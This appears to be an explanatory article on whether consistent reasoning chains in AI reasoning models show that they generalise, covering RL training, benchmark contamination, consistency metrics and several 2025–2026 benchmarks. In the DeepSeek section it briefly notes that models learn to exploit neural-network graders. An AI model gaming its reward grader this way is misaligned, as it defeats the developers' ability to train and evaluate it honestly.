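# Whether consistent reasoning chains in AI reasoning models show that they generalise beyond their training tasks

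## Reasoning models and the inference from consistency to generality

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate steps, sometimes many pages of them, before it gives an answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or chain for short. Like any language model, a reasoning model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input it uses to compute the next. Much of AI's progress in mathematics and programming since 2024 has come from these models.

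Reasoning models produce chains that resemble one another. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that the chains of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose chains anyone can read, repeatedly go through the same phases. The chain states the problem, breaks it into parts and works towards a first solution, then goes over that solution several times before the final answer. An orderly chain can have several causes, and only some of them apply beyond the training data. Seeing the same phases on a familiar problem and an unfamiliar one is therefore a reasonable but inconclusive basis for thinking that the model has learned a general way of solving problems and will cope with problems even less like those it was trained on.

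### From prompting to training

In 2022, users had to prompt a model to get it to write out a reasoning chain. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this by placing eight solved problems, with the working written out, before each new question. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution works out that the cans hold 6 balls before adding 5 and 6. In the paper's illustration, the model is then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only the answer, but when the example included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

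The technique more than doubled the scores of the largest models on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored lower than they did without them. The larger models' chains were sounder. Wei and colleagues examined 50 chains from a 137-billion-parameter model that ended in the right answer, and found that only two had reached it by coincidence. But they warned that a chain only suggests how a model might have reached its answer, and that the computation behind it remained an open question.

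OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to write a reasoning chain without being prompted to. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent on the chain. OpenAI did not release the raw chains or the training method, so the clearest public account of how such training works came a few months later from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

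The method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for what it produces instead of giving it text to imitate. DeepSeek used questions whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a single numerical result or a programming task with a set of test cases. For each question the model made 16 attempts, each a chain followed by an answer, and the program gave every attempt *i* a reward *r*. The training procedure then computed what DeepSeek calls the advantage of the attempt:

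advantage of attempt *i* = (*r* of attempt *i* − mean *r* of all 16) ÷ standard deviation of *r* over all 16

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The procedure makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once.

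The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a chain with two mistakes that cancel out gets +1.73, just like a flawless one, and a chain that goes wrong only in its last line gets the same −0.58 as gibberish. DeepSeek chose this deliberately because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided using neural networks to grade the steps because models learn to exploit such graders. The training did improve the model's answers. R1-Zero, the version that had only this training on top of its base model, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. Its chains also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work, often after the word "wait".

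DeepSeek did train the style of the chains directly. It gave R1-Zero a second reward for putting its chain and its answer between prescribed markers. To make the final model, R1, more readable, DeepSeek also trained on thousands of chains in a conversational style, rewarded chains for staying in one language, and later started again from the base model with some 600,000 filtered examples of reasoning. One would expect this training to produce a uniform style across subjects, whether or not the model has a general method. Marjanović and colleagues also looked briefly at two other models. The chains of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, resemble R1's, while those of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, follow a very different pattern. The style of a chain thus seems to depend on who trained the model as well as on the problem.

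### Degrees of novelty

A model's training distribution is the range of tasks and texts its developers trained it on, including how often each kind appears. A kind of problem that appears only twice in a trillion words is barely inside that distribution. Researchers call a test "out of distribution" when it is unlike the training data, but the term means little unless they specify how the test differs. The cafeteria problem can be changed to differ from the training data in at least seven ways.

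| What is new | The problem after the change | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | The cafeteria has 87 apples, uses 52 and buys 19. | Everything except the figures |
| The wording | A shelf holds 23 books, readers borrow 20 and a librarian brings back 6. | The two operations and their order |
| The version is rare | All the numbers are in base eight, so that the answer reads 11. | The method, under an uncommon convention |
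| There are more steps | The stock changes forty times before anyone counts it. | Each single step |
| Known steps in a new combination | The cafeteria divides the remaining apples equally among 3 tables. | Stock problems and sharing problems, each learned separately |
| A kind of step | After the lunch and the purchase 9 apples remain. How many were there at first? | The story, but the model has only ever worked forwards |
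| The field | The 6 apples came late. Does the supplier owe a refund under the contract? | Little beyond the setting |

Each of these labels depends on the model's training data as well as the problem. The backwards question requires a new kind of step only if the training data contained no questions like it, and a school algebra book contains hundreds. The order is also rough, since base eight may well be harder for a model than the three tables.

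*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines three of the degrees precisely for mathematics by matching training problems with test problems. For what the paper calls exploratory generalisation, the model trains on counting rectangles inside an octagon and is tested on a dodecagon. For compositional generalisation, it trains separately on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of polynomials, and is tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. For transformative generalisation, it trains on letter-counting problems that can be solved by listing cases, and the test requires a different idea, counting too many arrangements and subtracting the excess. Open Qwen models trained on such material improved notably on the harder instances, only to a limited extent on the combinations, and hardly at all on problems that required a new idea. The models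 date from 2025 and their training was narrow, but the result is a reason not to assume that success at one degree will carry over to the next.

Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data, makes a test less novel than the tester believes. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish exact duplicates, which repeat a test item verbatim apart from formatting, from semantic duplicates, which have the same logical core but different wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one test item is to write a program that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a program for the same task with different names and a different layout, and no search for matching strings would connect the two.

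They looked for such pairs in the data of Olmo 3, one of the few capable models with public training data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The filters that developers normally use to keep test items out of training data would each have removed at most 6.5% of these pairs.

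The benefit also spreads to items without a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on disguised versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, but did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark but not at the ability it is meant to measure. The detective puzzles are a weak control, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on them and they may be too hard for it to improve. Even when disguised copies made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real training data, scores on the unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points.

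### What outsiders can and cannot see

Judging how novel a test is for a model requires knowing what the model trained on, and for most models only the developer knows that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Legislation has helped only a little. California and the European Union require companies to publish summaries of their training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*), but a summary cannot show whether a particular problem, or a disguised copy of it, was included.

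Most models that anyone can download don't come with full details of their training data either. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. DeepSeek-R1 is typical in having public weights but private data. Even when the data are public, searching them for benchmark questions is laborious. Spiesberger and colleagues processed 260 gigabytes of text and used language models to judge possible matches, yet they covered only a 1% sample of the text from Olmo 3's first and largest training stage, along with all the data from later stages. They found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported results, appeared word for word in the team's reinforcement-learning data. The team has since corrected the mistake, but it had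 missed the overlap in data it assembled itself, so an outsider testing a closed model has little hope of ruling out the same problem.

Users also often cannot see the chains themselves. In 2024, OpenAI decided to show users a model-written summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring unaltered chains. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since adopted the same policy. The apparent consistency of the strongest models' chains may therefore come partly from the summaries.

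### The argument from consistency

Set out in full, the inference from orderly chains to general ability has three premises.

1. The chains are consistent across tasks, including unfamiliar ones.
2. The chain helps to produce the answer.
3. A general procedure explains the consistency better than memorised templates or shared biases do.

Therefore the model should also succeed on tasks further from its training.

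A template is a memorised solution pattern with slots for the details, such as "take the stock, subtract what went out, add what came in". A shared bias is a habit that training has instilled across all tasks, such as restating the question or checking the result twice. It makes reasoning chains resemble one another but does not itself solve the tasks.

The first premise requires a task that is unfamiliar to the model. A researcher can show that chains look alike on two tasks, but it is harder to show that one of the tasks was new to the model, because the training data may be secret or may contain disguised copies of the task.

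The argument needs the second premise because a consistent chain can show how the model reached its answer only if the chain helped produce that answer. Wei and colleagues found early support for this premise. In one test they replaced the chain with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem, and in another they moved the chain to after the answer. Models did about as well in both tests as they did with no chain, so for those models it mattered that the steps had content and came first. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that chains do improve newer models' results, but that the text need not match what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed without loss. The claim that chains help is therefore fairly easy to defend, but the argument needs the stronger claim that the consistent steps in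 the text are the ones that produce the answer.

The inference depends mostly on the third premise, on which specialists directly disagree. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that his company's model reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects "approximate retrieval", which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. Both views can explain a consistent reasoning chain, so consistency alone will not settle the dispute.

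A reasoning chain could plausibly help a model generalise beyond its training by breaking a new problem into steps the model has already learned. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that has learned to multiply single digits, multiply by ten and add, but has never seen a one-digit number multiplied by a two-digit one. Asked for 7 × 26, it can write 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

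They prove that the expected error of a model working in this way is at most the sum of two quantities. The first, the "oracle-trajectory risk", is the error on the last sub-question when all the earlier steps were right. It stays small as long as the last sub-questions resemble the training data. The second, the "trajectory-mismatch risk", is the further error from the model's own earlier answers leading it to a different last sub-question. For example, if the model takes 7 × 2 to be 15, it goes on to 150 and then to 192. Each line follows from the one before, but an error of 1 has become an error of 10. The second quantity can remain bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how strongly each step magnifies an error in its input.

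This supports the argument only in part, because the theory assumes a correct rule for splitting the problem into parts. A model that meets an unfamiliar problem has to find the split itself, and the third premise is about whether it can. Because errors grow, a model with a perfectly general procedure could also still fail on long problems, so the argument's premises make its conclusion likely but don't guarantee it.

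### Why the choice of test matters

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a consistent result should shift an opinion. For two rival explanations it takes a simple form:

odds after the test = odds before × (probability of consistency under a general procedure ÷ probability of consistency under templates)

The figures here are illustrative; nobody has measured them. An observer starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely. The first test changes only the numbers in the cafeteria problem. A general procedure would produce consistent chains with probability 0.9, and templates would do so with probability 0.6, since they are good at filling slots with new numbers. The ratio is 1.5, so the probability of a general procedure rises from 50% to 60%. The second test is one on which templates should break down, so their probability of producing consistent chains is only 0.1, while that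 of a general procedure is still 0.9. The ratio is 9, and the probability of a general procedure rises from 50% to 90%, even though the observer saw consistent chains in both cases. For a sceptic who starts at 20%, the first test raises the probability to 27% and the second to 69%.

Repeating the easy test does not make up the difference, because the results are not independent. A template that works on new numbers once will work on them every time, so after the first few successes the likelihood ratio for the next one is close to 1 rather than 1.5.

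Suspected contamination similarly weakens the evidence from the hard test. Suppose there is an even chance that the training data contained disguised copies of the test problems, and that with such copies templates would also produce consistency with probability 0.9. The overall probability that templates produce consistency is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, and the observer who began at 50% ends at 64% instead of 90%, even though nobody has shown that any copies exist. Publishing the training data would let testers replace the assumed even chance with a better-founded estimate.

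The calculation also assumes that only one of the two explanations can be true, but a model could well have a general procedure for arithmetic and little more than templates for contract law. In that case, a result on one kind of task is evidence mostly about that kind of task.

The models of 2026 fit neither explanation neatly. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, with Anthropic's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the proof by computer in November, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Three days later, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that leading models still occasionally fail at elementary tasks, and that several had miscounted the coffee mugs without steam in a picture.

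## Kinds of consistency and how each is measured

A reasoning chain can be consistent in one respect and not in another. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still do the next subtraction correctly, and it may count the mugs correctly if asked again. The premise that chains are consistent across tasks can therefore mean at least five things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others. The examples below are based on the problem of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6, leaving it with 9.

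| Kind | Meaning | A case where it is present and another kind is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Step coherence | Each step follows from the steps before it. | The model misreads 23 as 32 and writes 32 − 20 = 12 and 12 + 6 = 18. On a second try it reads the number correctly and answers 9, so it lacks repeat consistency. |
| Repeat consistency | The model gives the same result every time someone asks the same question. | The model always answers 9, but gets the same sum wrong when the story is about library books, so it lacks variant consistency. |
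| Variant consistency | The model succeeds on all versions of a problem that need the same reasoning. | The model solves both stories, but subtracts first in one and adds first in the other, so it lacks strategy consistency. |
| Strategy consistency | The model uses the same method on problems that share a structure. | The model adds up all the numbers in every story and answers 49 here, so it lacks variant consistency. |
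| Chain–answer agreement | The final answer is the one the chain arrives at. | The chain has 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 10, and the model answers 10, so it lacks step coherence. |

Repeat and variant consistency are easy to test because a program can compare only the final answers. Strategy consistency is harder to test because someone has to sort the chains by method, and two chains with very different wording may use the same one. To test chain–answer agreement, a program finds the last result in the chain and compares it with the answer. Agreement is a weaker property than faithfulness, which requires the chain to describe what led to the answer. For example, if a model reaches 9 before writing a chain that ends in 9, the chain and answer agree, but the chain may not show how the model reached 9.

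Even finding the answer in a model's response is error-prone. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, tested seven models on 975 questions. Their program first looked for the right answer anywhere in the response's text, so it could accept 25 when the answer was 5, or count the "d" in "drastic" as option D. It also compared whole responses across runs, so a model that gave the same answer in different words looked inconsistent. They corrected both mistakes, and the second correction changed their conclusions. Repeat consistency had been near zero for models that rephrased their answers, but after the correction it rose and fell almost exactly with accuracy.

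### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Treating agreement as a sign of correctness goes back to majority voting. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google had a model write many chains for the same question and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. The rationale is that many sound chains can lead to the right answer, while faulty chains tend to end in different wrong answers.

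Majority voting depends on faulty chains reaching different wrong answers. Suppose each chain is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and all the faulty chains end in the same wrong answer. A majority of five chains is then right 68% of the time. If each chain is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single chain. Voting makes the model's most likely answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct.

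*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found both effects in 8,000 runs by four models working as agents, which took a series of actions to complete each task. On questions where a model used at most two different sequences of actions across its runs, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% where it used four or more. Part of this difference arises because easy questions produce both agreement and right answers. Among 32 questions of medium difficulty, the more consistent runs were still more accurate for all four models, but among the 36 hardest they were less accurate for three of the four. Both groups are small, but tasks unlike the training data are more likely to be hard, so agreement may be least trustworthy on the tasks that matter most to the argument from consistency.

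Common measures of agreement don't depend on which answer is right. *LUMOS* (2026) takes 11 responses to a multiple-choice question and reports the share that give the most common answer. Şenol and colleagues take three responses and report the share of pairs that match. If a model answers 9, 9 and 10, the first measure is 2/3 and the second is 1/3. Answers of 27, 27 and 10 would give the same two scores.

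The number of possible answers also affects consistency scores. Two random guesses agree half the time on a yes/no question but almost never on an open numerical one, so scores on the two kinds of question are not comparable. Errors in extracting answers can also lower scores. Şenol and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.287 on a set of yes/no questions, one of the lowest scores in their results. But three yes/no answers always include at least one matching pair out of three, which gives a score of at least 0.333. The program that extracts the answers must have failed to find a yes or no in some responses, so part of the apparent inconsistency comes from how the responses were formatted.

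A model can also be consistently wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three language models to pick out the genes that pass a statistical threshold, and compared their lists with those from DESeq2, a standard program for analysing gene activity. Each model typically returned the same list every time, but some of these lists were empty or contained only wrong genes.

A steady overall score is even weaker evidence, because a model can get 80 of 100 questions right in every run without getting the same 80 right. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), the models' scores and ranking barely changed over five runs of a project management exam. Some of their weaknesses were equally stable, such as a tendency to misinterpret restrictive wording.

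### Success over repeated attempts

Measures of repeated success avoid the problem of consistent error by counting only right answers. Let *p* be the probability that a model solves a given problem on one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent. Then:

pass@1 = *p*

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts are right

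A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. For a problem with *p* = 0.9, pass@4 is 0.9999 and pass^4 is 0.656. The difference grows with *k* because each extra attempt makes at least one success more likely and success on every attempt less likely.

Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is useful to programmers when they have a reliable test for picking out the attempt that works. A customer-service agent gets only one attempt, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. Agents changed flights or returned goods for a customer simulated by another language model. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

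If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. Its actual score of 25% means that it solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. The simulated customer also worded its messages differently from one attempt to the next, so the test measured some variant consistency along with repeat consistency.

In practice *p* is unknown and testers estimate it. If a model gets *c* of *n* attempts right, Yao and colleagues use these estimates, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*:

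pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* ≈ C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

For example, if 5 of 6 attempts are right, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts leave out the wrong one. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or 0.33, while pass@4 is estimated at 1 and pass@1 at 0.83. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, uses a simpler estimate, (*c*/*n*)^*k*, which gives 0.48 here. This estimate is too high on average, but the difference shrinks with more attempts, and that benchmark uses 20 for each task.

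Many published results do not include enough data for any of these calculations. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers often report only pass@1 and too often base it on a single run. A model that scores 80% on one run might always solve the same 80% of the problems, or it might have an 80% chance of solving each one.

### Families of variants

The same idea extends from repeated attempts to different versions of a problem. A family is a set of prompts that need the same reasoning, such as the apples, the library books and two further stories. If the model's chances on the four versions are *p*₁ to *p*₄, then:

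family pass^*k* = *p*₁^*k* × *p*₂^*k* × *p*₃^*k* × *p*₄^*k*

One version that the model never solves is enough to bring this to zero, however well it does on the other three.

Suppose three models each answer 90% of prompts correctly, with one attempt at each prompt. The first model's errors are independent, so its chance of getting all four prompts in a family right is 0.9^4, or 65.6%. The second model gets every prompt wrong in 10% of families and every prompt right in the other 90%. The third model never makes more than one error in a family, so its errors are spread over 40% of families and it gets the other 60% fully right.

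| Where the errors fall | Families fully right | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the family | 65.6% | Random slips that could happen on any prompt |
| All in a tenth of the families | 90% | A skill the model lacks, or a misconception it applies every time |
| At most one in each family | 60% | A particular wording or layout that misleads the model |

The model with the best family score thus has the most definite gap in its abilities. Its 90% is evidence that it has a general procedure for most kinds of problem but not for a few. The 65.6% is harder to interpret, since a model with a perfectly general procedure could get that score by making random errors in carrying it out. Repeated attempts help to separate the causes, because a random error will usually disappear on the next try, while a misleading wording will keep causing errors.

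### Humanity's First Exam

According to Kelly and colleagues, Humanity's First Exam is the first test to combine repeated attempts with variants across elementary text and image tasks. Google DeepMind released it on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each targeting a single skill, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic or following an instruction about format. In one prompt, the task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign. Prompts in the same family differ in wording, objects or layout but share the same underlying logic.

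The exam's main score is family pass^4. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 right answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The testers sampled each prompt six times, and the score evidently averages over the ways of choosing four attempts from those six, as in the estimate above, because the best score, 92.4%, doesn't match any whole number of families out of 136. If so, a single wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts its credit from 1 to 1/3.

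Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96–98% of prompts right on one try, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4 (range 80.5–92.4%). All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which gives credit for succeeding at least once, so no family was entirely beyond them. Across the 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The weakest model scored 18.6% on family pass^4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, although it is one of the strongest models on other tests.

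The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent and equally likely everywhere, its family pass^4 would have been 0.978^16, or about 70%. The actual figure was 92.4%, so its errors cluster in a small number of families. These errors make up 2.2% of all answers and affect at least 7.6% of families, so Astra is wrong on at most about 29% of attempts within the affected families. It seems to find some families harder but still usually succeeds on them, which fits neither general carelessness nor the complete absence of a skill.

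All these scores are lower than they would be on ordinary elementary questions because of how the questions were chosen. Kelly and colleagues used AI mistakes widely shared on social media to list the skills to test, then wrote new seed questions. In May and June 2026 they asked five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) each candidate question four times, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Seed questions also had to be simple and relatable, and a model's failure on them had to be surprising. At least three of four human raters correctly answered each seed question in the final exam.

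A question can pass this filter through bad luck. If each of the five models had a 1% chance of error on a question, that question would still have an 18% chance of producing at least one error in the 20 attempts. Other questions pass because they expose a real weakness. Both kinds are more common in the exam than in everyday use, so the scores don't measure how often a model fails at simple tasks in general. The filter also widens the gap between the scores for one try and sixteen, because it removes many of the questions that models always get right. It may also affect the ranking. Four of the five models used to find failures came from Google and Anthropic, and the top two models on the exam are OpenAI's, though this could be a coincidence.

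The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. The leading models scored higher on a single attempt. "Elementary" here means that most people can do the task, though they sometimes make mistakes.

Most of the remaining errors are in vision, which accounts for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks this down: 31% of all wrong answers involve a misjudged position, direction or path, and 23% a miscount of distinct objects. Some concentration is to be expected because images accompany 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), but the figures imply that a prompt with an image was about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as one without.

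Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. This limits what the exam can show about reasoning chains. If a model detects three mugs where there are four, its answer will be wrong even if its chain is coherent and its method is general. The failures are strong evidence that the models are less reliable than their best results suggest, but only the failures on text, which are the smaller share, bear directly on whether the models reason in a general way.

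### BrainBench

A text-only test gives a different result, though for older models. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 short questions, each with a built-in trap. In one, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the user asks whether to walk or sail. The short distance suggests walking, but the boat has to be at the dock to be repaired. A model that always picks walking for short distances shows repeat consistency and strategy consistency, even though it gets questions like this wrong every time.

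Tang defines accuracy as the share of right answers across all runs, and consistency as the share of questions that a model gets right in every run. These are the pass@1 and pass^*k* described above, with *k* equal to the number of runs. On average, accuracy was 10.3 points higher than consistency.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
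| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 but less consistent, so which model looks better depends on the measure. Measured consistency also depends on the number of runs. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the results fit three. Each category has five questions, so ten runs would give 50 answers and percentages in multiples of 2. Tang reports a change of 26.7 points in one category, which matches 4 of the 15 answers that three runs would give. With ten runs, consistency would probably have been lower and the gap wider.

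Opus 4.6 got 74 questions right every time. It was right on about a quarter of its attempts at the other 26, which added only 6.3 points to its accuracy. These errors are mostly persistent, unlike Astra's occasional ones on Humanity's First Exam, and they look more like a shared tendency than random slips. Extended thinking, which lets a model write a longer chain before it answers, raised the accuracy of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about three points each, and it made the results worse in some categories.

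All eight models answered the same three questions wrongly in every run. Tang interprets these as shared blind spots, but BrainBench has no formal human baseline, so some of the questions may be ambiguous or have a debatable answer key. Agreement among models is no better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among runs of one model, especially if the models learned from much the same text.

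### Scoring the steps

Step coherence is the property readers notice most in a chain and the hardest to score. Human graders can mark each step, as Wei and colleagues did with their 50 chains, but this is slow, especially when a current model's chain runs to many pages, and advanced mathematics requires an expert grader. Researchers therefore often use another model as the judge. The judge may be a large language model given the chain and grading instructions, or a small classifier trained to spot contradictions.

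Şenol and colleagues used a classifier. It takes each sentence of a chain together with the next one and labels the pair as a contradiction, as neutral, or as an entailment, which means that the second sentence follows from the first. The score is:

coherence = 1 − (pairs labelled as contradictions ÷ all pairs of neighbouring sentences)

A chain of five sentences has four pairs of neighbouring sentences, so one contradictory pair gives a score of 0.75. This is a weak test of coherence, since a sentence unrelated to the one before it counts as neutral and doesn't lower the score. The classifier also misses any contradiction between sentences that are not neighbours, and a one-sentence answer automatically scores 1.

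Coherence by this measure had no detectable relation to accuracy. The correlation was −0.083 across 28 combinations of model and question set, although so few data points cannot exclude a moderate relation in either direction. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had the highest coherence of the seven models and the lowest accuracy. On the yes/no questions, its chains scored 0.974 for coherence, while 52% of its answers were right, about what random guessing would achieve. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result reflects the scorer as much as the models. Şenol and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers of this kind agreed only moderately with human judges, with correlations of at most 0.453.

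Formal checkers are far stricter. The model writes its argument in a logical language, and a program verifies that every step follows by the rules. Mathematicians can therefore accept a checked proof without relying on the fluency of the chain. For problems in ordinary language, however, a person or a model must first translate the premises, and the checker does not test whether the translation is right.

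*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested how often GPT-5 reached the same verdict in three runs on 203 logic problems. It did so 93.6% of the time under the baseline procedure, but only 71.9% of the time when it had to translate the premises first and prove the conclusion in a separate stage. The researchers found that the model often translated the same sentence differently from run to run, for instance with "all" in one and "some" in another. A premise such as "dogs chase cats" allows both readings, and a conclusion may follow from one but not the other. The checker would rightly approve each proof, so every chain could be coherent even though the verdicts disagreed.

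Conversely, larger models can vary in how they reason even when their answers stay the same, a finding that Şenol and colleagues attribute to a 2025 study by J. Liu and colleagues. In Şenol and colleagues' own results, all seven models scored higher for the similarity of their chains across runs than for the agreement of their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 0.91 for similarity and 0.78 for agreement. These figures don't show that the reasoning was more stable than the answers, because the two scales are not comparable. The similarity score compares the meaning of words in context, and it tends to be high for any two English texts on the same subject, including two chains that solve a problem by different methods.

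Consistency is easier to measure in agents, because a program can compare their actions exactly. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and most consistent of the four models, yet it still used an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions on the same question. Using several methods can be a strength, as when a person checks a sum in two ways. But it means we can't conclude from identical answers alone that a model used the same method each time.

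## Tests on models whose training data are fully known

When researchers train a network from scratch on program-generated examples, they can list all of its training data. They can therefore check whether a test problem is new to the network, and in what respect, and rule out disguised copies. However, these examples are usually the network's only training data, so the results may not carry over to a model trained on much of the internet.

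Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models on a system of letter puzzles called DataAlchemy and concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Other researchers have found that chains help models solve new combinations of familiar steps. Differences in what the training examples contained explain most of the disagreement.

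### Letter strings and two operations

Each DataAlchemy problem consists of a short string of letters and the labels of the operations to perform on it. The main experiments use two operations, here called ROT and SHIFT. ROT replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z, so APPL becomes NCCY. SHIFT moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. In its chain, the model writes the string produced by the first operation and names the remaining operation, then it gives its answer. The two operations can be combined into four two-step tasks.

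| Task on APPL | String in the chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROT, then ROT | NCCY | APPL |
| ROT, then SHIFT | NCCY | CCYN |
| SHIFT, then ROT | PPLA | CCYN |
| SHIFT, then SHIFT | PPLA | PLAP |

Zhao and colleagues trained models on some of these tasks and tested them on others. They counted a response as an exact match only if the whole chain and the answer were both correct.

| Condition | Example of training | Example of test | Exact match |
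|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | ROT, ROT | ROT, ROT on the same kind of string | 100% |
| New composition | The three tasks other than SHIFT, SHIFT | SHIFT, SHIFT | 0.01% |
| Partly out of distribution | ROT, ROT | ROT, SHIFT | 0% |
| Out of distribution | ROT, ROT | SHIFT, SHIFT | 0% |

The two zeros are weak evidence about reasoning, because the training data in those conditions never showed what SHIFT does, and neither a model nor a person could work that out from the label. The new composition is the important test. These models had practised each operation as both a first and a second step, but still failed on almost every string.

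Even the 0.01% looks like luck. Zhao and colleagues traced the successes to strings such as ANAN, which both ROT and SHIFT turn into NANA, so it doesn't matter which one the model applies. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported figure.

### Right steps with wrong answers

Scoring the chain and the answer separately gave a stranger result.

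| Trained on | Tested on | Chain right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three tasks | SHIFT, SHIFT | 100% | 0.01% |
| The other three tasks | ROT, ROT | 100% | 0.01% |
| ROT, SHIFT only | SHIFT, ROT | 0% | 100% |
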